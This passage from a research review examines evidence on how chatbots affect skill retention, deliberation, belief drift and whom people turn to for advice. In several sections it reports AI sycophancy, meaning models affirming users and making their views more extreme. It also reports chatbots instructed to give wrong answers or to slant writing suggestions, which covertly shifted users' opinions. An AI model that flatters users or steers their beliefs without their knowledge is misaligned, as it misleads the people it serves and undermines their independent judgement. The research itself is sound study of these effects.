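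### Brain recordings and surveys

Neither of the two 2025 works often cited as proof that chatbots weaken the mind proves it. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. ChatGPT users showed the least engagement. This doesn't show that they lost any ability, just as taking a lift instead of the stairs doesn't show that someone's legs have weakened. To find a loss, the researchers had to see how people managed once ChatGPT was taken away. They did this in a fourth session, but only 18 people took part, and only some of them had been using ChatGPT.

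In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich reports a survey in which people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking and handed more mental work to tools. Shen and Tamkin point out that such surveys are observational and may not show what AI causes. For example, people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

People's own accounts of decline have a different weakness, because people can misjudge their own skill, as the overconfident Turkish students did. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected testimonials from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, some of whom described their abilities as withering. These testimonials are good evidence of a worry and of how dependence feels, but poor evidence of skill.

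### Tutors and other evidence of gains

Chatbots can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive mathematics hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, although its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints.

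Fan describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to a chatbot raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the chatbot write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had access to it. In another trial, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding with empathy. They came up with their own responses, which an AI judged and guided, and they improved by almost one standard deviation.

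Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 reached different results in ordinary teaching:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most (Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*).
- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, the learning site Khan Academy produced small gains with an AI tutor, much like its gains without one. Students seldom used the tutor (Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away*).
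- At a US university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when researchers compared sections of the same course. The trial involved 30 instructors (Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*).

These trials differ in country, age group, product and outcome, so we can't tell which difference matters. Supervision may matter, since teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone. Few students in the Tennessee trial relied on a tutor, so its result is weak evidence of what happens to those who do. A final grade can also reflect coursework, so it measures skill less directly than a test taken without AI.

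Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, report more favourable results than the removal experiments. One that Fan cites found a large average gain of 0.7 standard deviations from ChatGPT. But pooled figures often mix tests taken with AI and tests taken without it, and only the tests taken without AI measure skill. A more careful analysis of mathematics education put the gain at 0.42, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72, and found substantial signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. In a review of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to detect the effects they were designed to detect.

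It is unclear whether results from older models apply to current ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, found no significant difference between studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, perhaps because classroom tasks seldom needed the better model. Both models are now several generations old, and the meta-analysis did not test whether results differ for today's agents, which can complete a whole assignment unprompted.

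### Where a loss appears, and how large it is

The loss is best established for people who are still learning a skill and let the AI produce the answers. Studies have found it in fractions, reading comprehension, school mathematics and programming. The most reliable figure for a single short session comes from the repeated fraction experiment, which found a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations immediately afterwards. The 0.74 figure for programmers may reflect a harder task, but small studies tend to overestimate effects, and Shen and Tamkin's own pilot with 20 people gave 1.7.

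Here, a person is a "learner" only in relation to a particular skill. A programmer with ten years' experience is a learner when she starts using an unfamiliar software library, and a first-year student may already write well.

When the AI gives hints or explanations, the results range from no detectable loss to a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The university trial suggests that calling an AI a "tutor" doesn't guarantee that students keep their skills, since they can ask many tutors for answers too. A loss of persistence after a short session is plausible but unproven, because the largest experiment did not find a significant one.

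Evidence is thinnest for people like the insurance clerk, who could do the work well before the chatbot arrived. The nearest studies concern doctors and a different kind of AI, and their results range from no measurable change to a drop of 6 percentage points in detection. Applying the loss of 0.2 to every chatbot user would assume that a billion people are all learners copying answers. Measuring the loss for clerks would require a trial that gave the chatbot to some insurance offices, chosen at random, and not to others. After a year, clerks in both groups would summarise the same ten claims without it, and again a few weeks later.

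## Measuring reduced deliberation

A trial like that would show whether clerks can still write a summary unaided, but not whether they open the claim file when they have the chatbot. To measure reduced deliberation, researchers let people keep using the AI, make some of its answers wrong and count how often people accept the wrong ones.

### Signs that someone has stopped to think

Many experiments use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The best-known one comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, so someone who answers 10 cents probably didn't check.

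A user who copies the wrong answer "10 cents" from a chatbot might have made the same mistake alone, so these experiments also need a group that works without AI.

The time people spend on an answer can also indicate how much they deliberate. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and judged users by their errors. It recommends also recording how long people examine an answer and how quickly they accept it. But a longer time doesn't always mean more deliberation. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In their second experiment, people with ChatGPT took about 52 minutes and people without it about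 25, partly because the first group had to write to ChatGPT about every problem. In the first experiment, 59% of users described relying heavily on ChatGPT, for instance by pasting in the question and taking the answer.

Researchers also ask people how confident they are, and some let them answer "I don't know".

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials (a trial is one person's attempt at one puzzle). Each participant attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Most could choose to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

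In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 people with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The paper's abstract gives these differences as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15. Both figures include every puzzle where the chatbot was available, although people opened the chat on only about half of them.

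Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which they define more narrowly than usual, as delegating part of a task while continuing to reason about it. However, their experiments did not observe reasoning directly. They counted a trial as surrender if the participant opened the chat, got a wrong answer and submitted it. Someone who studied the AI's explanation and found it convincing would count the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

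Press reports give two rates for how often people followed a chatbot's wrong answers. The first, 73.2%, pools all three of the paper's experiments but counts only trials in which the chatbot was wrong and the person had opened the chat. In another 19.7% of those trials, people rejected the chatbot's answer and found the right one, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it and were still wrong. Kyle Orland's article for Ars Technica, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, gives the 73.2% figure and mentions more than 9,500 trials, so readers could mistake it for the rate across all of them. The second rate, about 80%, is the rounded figure from the first experiment alone (79.8%).

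The drop in accuracy is a better guide than either figure to the share of people whom the chatbot misled. In the first experiment, people opened the chat in 52.8% of the trials in which it was wrong, so they followed its wrong advice in about 42% of those trials. Many of them would have given the tempting answer anyway, since people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. On balance, the wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by about 14 per 100 puzzles.

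### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Under this time pressure, accuracy without AI fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chat at least twice, it fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People who used a correct chatbot under time pressure therefore still did much better than those who had more time but no AI. Time pressure did not make people open the chat more often.

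In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed the chatbot slightly more often when it was right (92.2%, against 87.6%), so they had not become suspicious of everything it wrote. Because the rewards and feedback came together, we cannot tell from this experiment which of them helped.

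Money alone seems to help a little. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about film details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, the researchers paid some people 10 cents for each right answer, charged them 10 cents for each wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. Among people who could consult AI, those with money at stake declined 8% of the questions and those without declined 2%. People with money at stake but no AI declined 41%.

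Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was bad, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has some reason to trust it about a film. The experiments did not test whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same extent.

The evidence for feedback is stronger. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026), people discussed science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently correct chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the correct one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Most users are closer to the no-feedback condition,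 because they ask about things they don't know and may never find out whether the answer was right.

### Who resisted

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following the chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. In the pooled results, people with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and people who enjoy effortful thinking were better at resisting wrong answers, but neither trait predicted who followed the chatbot in the time-pressure experiment. Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted more.

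These are only correlations, and distrust has a downside too. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching for information and found that those who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

### How often the AI must be right

Whether deference helps on average depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share *p*. With the rounded figures from Shaw and Nave's abstract, having the chatbot changes average accuracy by

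25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) percentage points

This is zero when *p* = 15/40, or 37.5% (36% with unrounded figures). Above that level, people do better with the chatbot than without it. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people used it in the same way, they would gain 21 points.

These participants accepted most of the wrong answers they saw but would still have gained from a chatbot that was right only half the time, so deferring to an AI is not a harm in itself. Shaw and Nave say that surrender can be adaptive, or even optimal, when the system is statistically better than the person.

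The break-even point varies with how well people do alone, as the same calculation for two groups in the third experiment shows.

| Group | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

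Bad advice could reduce accuracy more for people who were trying harder. Someone who copies every answer breaks even when the AI is as accurate as they would be on their own. A specialist who is right 95% of the time would do worse by copying an AI that is right 90% of the time.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If each mistake the AI causes does five times as much harm as each mistake it prevents, the loss of 15 points counts as 75, and the AI must be right 75% of the time to break even.

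Average accuracy doesn't capture the effect of everyone making the same mistake. If three clerks vote on whether a claim is fraudulent, and each is right 70% of the time with independent mistakes, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all three instead copy a chatbot that is right 75% of the time, each clerk becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 75% of the time, because all three are wrong whenever the chatbot is.

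Relying on AI may also weaken people's ability to notice its mistakes, and the break-even calculation can make this look like a benefit. For example, suppose a clerk copies every answer from a chatbot that is right half the time, and her unaided accuracy falls over the years from 60% to 40%. Copying would at first make her less accurate than working alone and later make her more accurate, although the chatbot has not improved. The fair comparison is with how accurate she would have been if she had never relied on it.

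Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job or forgive a friend, have no right answer, so researchers cannot average the accuracy of people's decisions. They can still study whether people considered their own reasons before accepting the advice, and whether people take on a chatbot's opinions, but they need measures other than accuracy.

### Confidence after AI help

The evidence on confidence suggests that many people who defer to an AI are sure of the answer and do not realize that they are relying on the AI. The table compares the film questions without money at stake, Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and the second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. For the logic problems, "confidence" means people's estimates of their own scores, converted to percentages.

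| Task | How often the AI was right | Confidence: no AI / AI | Correct: no AI / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film details | Almost never | 30 / 76 | 28% / 10% |
| Tempting puzzles | About half the time | 65 / 77 | 46% / 51% |
| Logic problems | About 68% of the time | 68 / 86 | 49% / 67% |

Confidence with AI stayed between 76 and 86 while accuracy ranged from 10% to 67%, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and scales differ. Similarly, in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people's average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after they discussed the last question with the chatbot, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

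On the logic problems, however, AI did not increase overconfidence on average, because ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount. People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems out of 20, and people without it by 3.9. Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore goes too far if it means that AI caused the overestimate.

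Average confidence also doesn't show whether people know which of their answers are doubtful. In the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT users' confidence averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. That small difference gives users little help in deciding what to check. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* examined diagnostic decisions and found that confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked without AI.

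Knowing more about AI may not solve the problem. Fernandes and colleagues found that people with more technical knowledge of AI tended to judge their own scores less accurately, although the correlation was weak.

### Getting people to check again

A general warning is easy to give but unlikely to be enough. Jones and colleagues warned all participants that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically, but in the first experiment the chatbot still persuaded people on 79% of the final questions.

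*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research in which explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Checking is easier in this sense for a sum with its working shown, but often not for a summary of a 40-page file.

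Another approach is to add friction through what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, such as hiding the AI's answer until the user has committed to their own. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions these have reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing functions failed, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Shaw and Nave's pooled results suggest that such people need the help most.

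Tests of friction should also count good answers that people wrongly reject. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) does this for AI-assisted writing by recording both the errors people missed and their needless corrections. Most of the designs it compared did not differ significantly in how many errors people missed. Other ideas remain proposals. Daniela da Silva Fernandes suggests that chatbots ask users to explain their reasoning, and Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, suggest showing several AI personas with different views side by side.

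Rewards and feedback have better evidence, but they cost money and require someone who knows the right answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, they raised accuracy with the chatbot from 49.6% to 63.3%. Participants received 20 cents for every right answer, so each additional right answer cost about 92 cents, excluding the lottery prize.

For routine work, the main drawback of checking is the time it takes. Suppose the insurance clerk spent two minutes checking each of her 1,000 summaries and caught 9 of the 12 extra mistakes a year. The checks would take 33 of the 400 hours the chatbot saves her, or nearly 4 hours for each mistake caught. If she checked only the 100 largest claims and caught 3 mistakes, she would spend just over an hour for each one caught, but 9 customers would still receive the wrong payment.

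## Measuring drift in beliefs and in whose advice people seek

Researchers can mark a puzzle answer immediately, but belief drift is harder to measure because it builds up over many conversations and often concerns questions with no agreed answer. In the case of the man who came to believe, correctly, that crime in his city was falling, a researcher judging the chatbot's effect would need to know which way his belief moved, how far, whether it ended up closer to the truth, how long the change lasted and whether he noticed it.

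To measure the direction and size of a shift, researchers need to ask people the same question before and after they use the chatbot, and they need a comparison group. They also need a standard, such as the crime statistics, to judge whether people's beliefs became more accurate, and a further survey weeks later to see whether the shift lasted. To measure how aware people are of the shift, researchers can ask them whether the chatbot influenced them and compare their answers with how much they shifted.

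When a chatbot affirms whatever each person already thinks, people's views can drift without changing the average. Suppose one user rates her support for gun control at 40 out of 100 and another rates his at 60, and after a month they answer 30 and 70. Their average is still 50, but the gap between them has doubled. Studies of sycophancy therefore measure how extreme people's views are, or the gap between people who began on opposite sides.

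In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) expect people's confidence to rise over repeated conversations even when they learn nothing new. The paper has no data to test this conjecture.

### Belief offloading

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a more specific process, in which people hand over to an AI system the work of forming or maintaining a belief. They set three conditions:

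- Uptake: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote.
- Formation: the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- Integration: the belief persists and guides the person's reasoning and actions in other situations.

One of their examples is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer starts shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" group, although their own beliefs might have led them to the cheaper Aldi.

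The paper introduces belief offloading as a concept but doesn't show how common it is. The definition formally requires all three conditions, but Guingrich and colleagues add that earlier stages may already qualify, so researchers have to choose which stages to count. Requiring integration would take long follow-up and find fewer cases than counting uptake alone. Most experiments on belief change test only uptake.

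### Affirmation in personal conflicts

Sycophancy is a likely cause of belief drift because a chatbot that keeps agreeing gives people little reason to reconsider. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The 51% figure needs some caution because, on posts chosen this way, any disagreement with the community had to be in the writer's favour.

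They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1.0 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, at 1.6 and 2.1 points for being in the right and 1.0 and 1.3 points for willingness to repair. Telling people that the reply came from a human instead of an AI made no significant difference.

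In the imagined conflicts, the other group read a reply that sided with the Reddit community and said they were in the wrong. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of affirmation and criticism, and does not show what people would have thought without a reply.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a supplementary experiment with 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic group did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral group did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but criticism from their comparison chatbot may explain part of the larger effects they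 found.

### Political views and everyday decisions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political views with 3,285 people. Some discussed an issue such as gun control or abortion with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, others did so with one instructed to challenge them, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), the validating chatbot made views 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.0 points, while the challenging one made views 2.3 points less extreme.

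Without special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o did not make views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. They also found that agreement alone did not shift people's views. The validating chatbot made views more extreme than the challenging one did only when the chatbots supplied facts, which suggests that a one-sided selection of facts caused the difference. People still saw the validating chatbot as unbiased.

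The broadest test of ordinary chatbots suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another participant. People first said which way they were leaning. Random assignment then determined whether they talked with an ordinary chatbot, talked with a more sycophantic version or went straight to the decision.

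The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported a person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet it brought people with opposite initial leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with right answers. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Even the more sycophantic version left people no further apart than those who had no chatbot.

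A likely explanation is that a chatbot can favour the user's side and still be informative. Someone inclined to put all her savings into shares might read three arguments for doing so and one against, and only the one against might be new to her.

People had only just formed many of these leanings, and may hold more firmly to their views on abortion or a quarrel with a sister. The experiment also tested single conversations, not months of them. The views of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than other people's did, which is some evidence that habitual users are not more easily polarised, though they may differ from other people in other ways.

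### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

AI can also influence people while they write. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) reports the figures in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people each wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing a key. The researchers had instructed GPT-3.5 to slant these suggestions in favour of testing.

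People who wrote with AI suggestions ended up with opinions nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, with 1,097 people and four other topics, the researchers had recorded everyone's opinion weeks beforehand. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, but not in the control group. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

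One possible reason is that the assistant chooses which ideas people consider. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but could judge only the ideas the assistant offered. The study did not strictly test causes. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch with more than 1,500 people, in which those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it.

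These experiments show that people can fail to notice a change in their own opinions. Because the researchers slanted the suggestions on purpose, the results don't show how much ordinary writing tools change opinions. Autocomplete is also not a conversation, so the half-point figure should not be applied to chatbots without adjustment.

### How long a changed belief lasts

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so the half-point shift may not have lasted. Better evidence on durability comes from experiments in which chatbots argue openly for a position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people. A month after a conversation, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on political attitudes remained. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to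 make their claims less accurate.

When chatbots correct false beliefs, the effect can last even longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, equivalent to going from 80% sure to 64% sure, and had not risen again two months later.

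People don't seem to change their minds merely because a machine has authority. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that talking to a language model reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025). Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues found that chatbots reduced health-related conspiracy beliefs despite being seen as AI, not because of it (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026). Suspicion can weaken the effect, however, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found when ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions. People may find it easier to resist an argument they recognise as one than a phrase that appears while they type.

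In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to argue for the truth. Jones and colleagues had a chatbot argue for wrong answers, and their experiments show that the same kind of conversation can also lead people away from the truth. The accuracy gain Conlon and Schwardmann found is therefore better evidence about ordinary chatbots, but they did not test whether it lasted.

Evidence on repeated exposure is even scarcer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and each time saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the system disagreed with them. Their own judgements also became more biased. The system was not a chatbot, and judging faces is very different from forming political opinions.

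### Turning to a chatbot instead of a friend

People's beliefs can stay the same while their choice of adviser changes. Ibrahim and colleagues examined this in five studies with 3,075 people. In the first, 228 people said they valued emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one felt they received more emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but no more useful information.

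The third study asked 592 people about a future conversation with a friend, partner or relative. After talking with the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand their problem (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

The fourth study lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

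| Outcome | Difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from the AI, relative to friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | No |
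| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |

The sycophantic group also felt no more certain of their views than the neutral group. The two significant effects were small. On seven-point scales, people's preference for asking friends or family over the AI shrank by 0.37 points, and average social satisfaction was 5.51 instead of 5.70.

Ibrahim and colleagues named four primary outcomes in advance, and only one of them, advice-seeking, changed. Social satisfaction was a planned exploratory measure. The group without AI did not complete the weekly surveys on advice-seeking and satisfaction, so these results compare the sycophantic chatbot only with other chatbots. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, which is weaker evidence of drift than a shift that grew each week.

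The shift was not concentrated among people with weak social ties or agreeable personalities, or among those who already trusted AI advice. This suggests that a harm severity distribution should represent it as a small change in many users rather than a large change in a vulnerable few.

In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. There may be a limit to how much affirmation people want, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

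In a longer test, the four-week ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 participants to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed whether these participants preferred to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues.

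| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before / after | Would choose a human: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% / 43.2% | 82.6% / 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% / 34.4% | 80.5% / 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% / 19.0% | 83.1% / 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% / 31.9% | 82.1% / 76.5% |

Only people who discussed personal topics showed a significantly larger fall in choosing a human than the non-personal group. This is good evidence that personal conversations changed people's preferences. But nobody tracked whom people actually turned to afterwards, and choosing an AI need not be a loss for someone who has nobody to call at night.

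Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The counts in the paper imply that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen the AI before they talked to anyone. Most of the difference therefore came from people becoming more willing to choose a human after talking to one, rather than from people becoming more willing to choose an AI after talking to it.

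### When many people come to think alike

A narrowing of ideas is visible only across a group. Suppose 100 residents write to their council about a plan to close a street to cars, and together they raise 12 different problems. The next year, they all use the same chatbot to write about a similar plan. Every letter is clearer than before, but together they raise only four problems, so the council doesn't hear about eight others it might have needed to consider.

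There is some evidence that writing converges in this way. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI suggestions made people's writing more Western in style. The choice of tool also matters. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites a study by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of essays depended on how varied the assistant's suggestions were.

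The evidence for convergence of opinion is less direct. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model could sway a whole population if many people use it. If everyone's support for a policy rose by half a point on a five-point scale, moving the average from 2.8 to 3.3, a majority against it might become a majority in favour. But opinions would not have converged, because the differences between people would be as large as before.

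Conlon and Schwardmann found that differences shrank, at least between people who had leaned in opposite directions. They present this as reassuring, and in tasks with right answers it largely is, because accuracy rose. In decisions that depend on personal values, such as how much to give away, the same convergence could mean that people had considered more arguments or that they had adopted the chatbot's priorities. People felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but the writing experiments show that people can be influenced without being aware of it.

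To detect convergence in a trial, researchers have to compare the spread of answers in each group as well as the average. They should also assign whole offices or classes to the same chatbot and test whether members working together still raise as many different ideas.

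## Finding out whether small effects last and add up

Most experiments on chatbots last between a few minutes and a few weeks, but people use chatbots for years. Multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions is not a reliable way to estimate the long-term effect. In the repeated fraction experiment, about 15 minutes with GPT-5 lowered unaided performance by 0.2 standard deviations. If the same loss occurred on 250 working days and the losses added up, the average user would end the year 50 standard deviations behind, equivalent to a score of −650 on a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

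Multiplying the loss from one session by the number of sessions does not give a reliable total, because part of the loss may disappear within an hour and a second session might do less harm than the first. A short experiment can also miss harm, because a skill that takes weeks to fade will look intact after 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* warns of eroded abilities only "if such effects accumulate", and its experiments did not test whether they do.

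A loss lasts if it is still there some time after the person stops using the chatbot. It adds up if continued use makes it larger. Studies can find either without the other.

### Four patterns over 50 weeks

Suppose the insurance clerk needs 20 minutes to write a summary unaided, and her first week with a chatbot makes her 6 seconds slower. The table shows what happens to that loss over 50 weeks of use under four assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

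| Pattern | What happens each week | Slower after 1 week | After 10 weeks | After 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | She recovers from each loss before the next one | 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Levelling off | Each new loss is 10% smaller than the last | 6 seconds | 39 seconds | 1 minute |
| Steady addition | Each new loss is 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Compounding | Each new loss is 5% larger than the last | 6 seconds | 1 minute 15 seconds | 21 minutes |

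Losses might compound if a slower clerk hands more of her work to the chatbot and so practises even less. They could not compound for long, because after 100 weeks she would need more than four extra hours per summary. Losses could plausibly level off for a skill that people can only partly lose, as they do in the curve for unused skills in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*.

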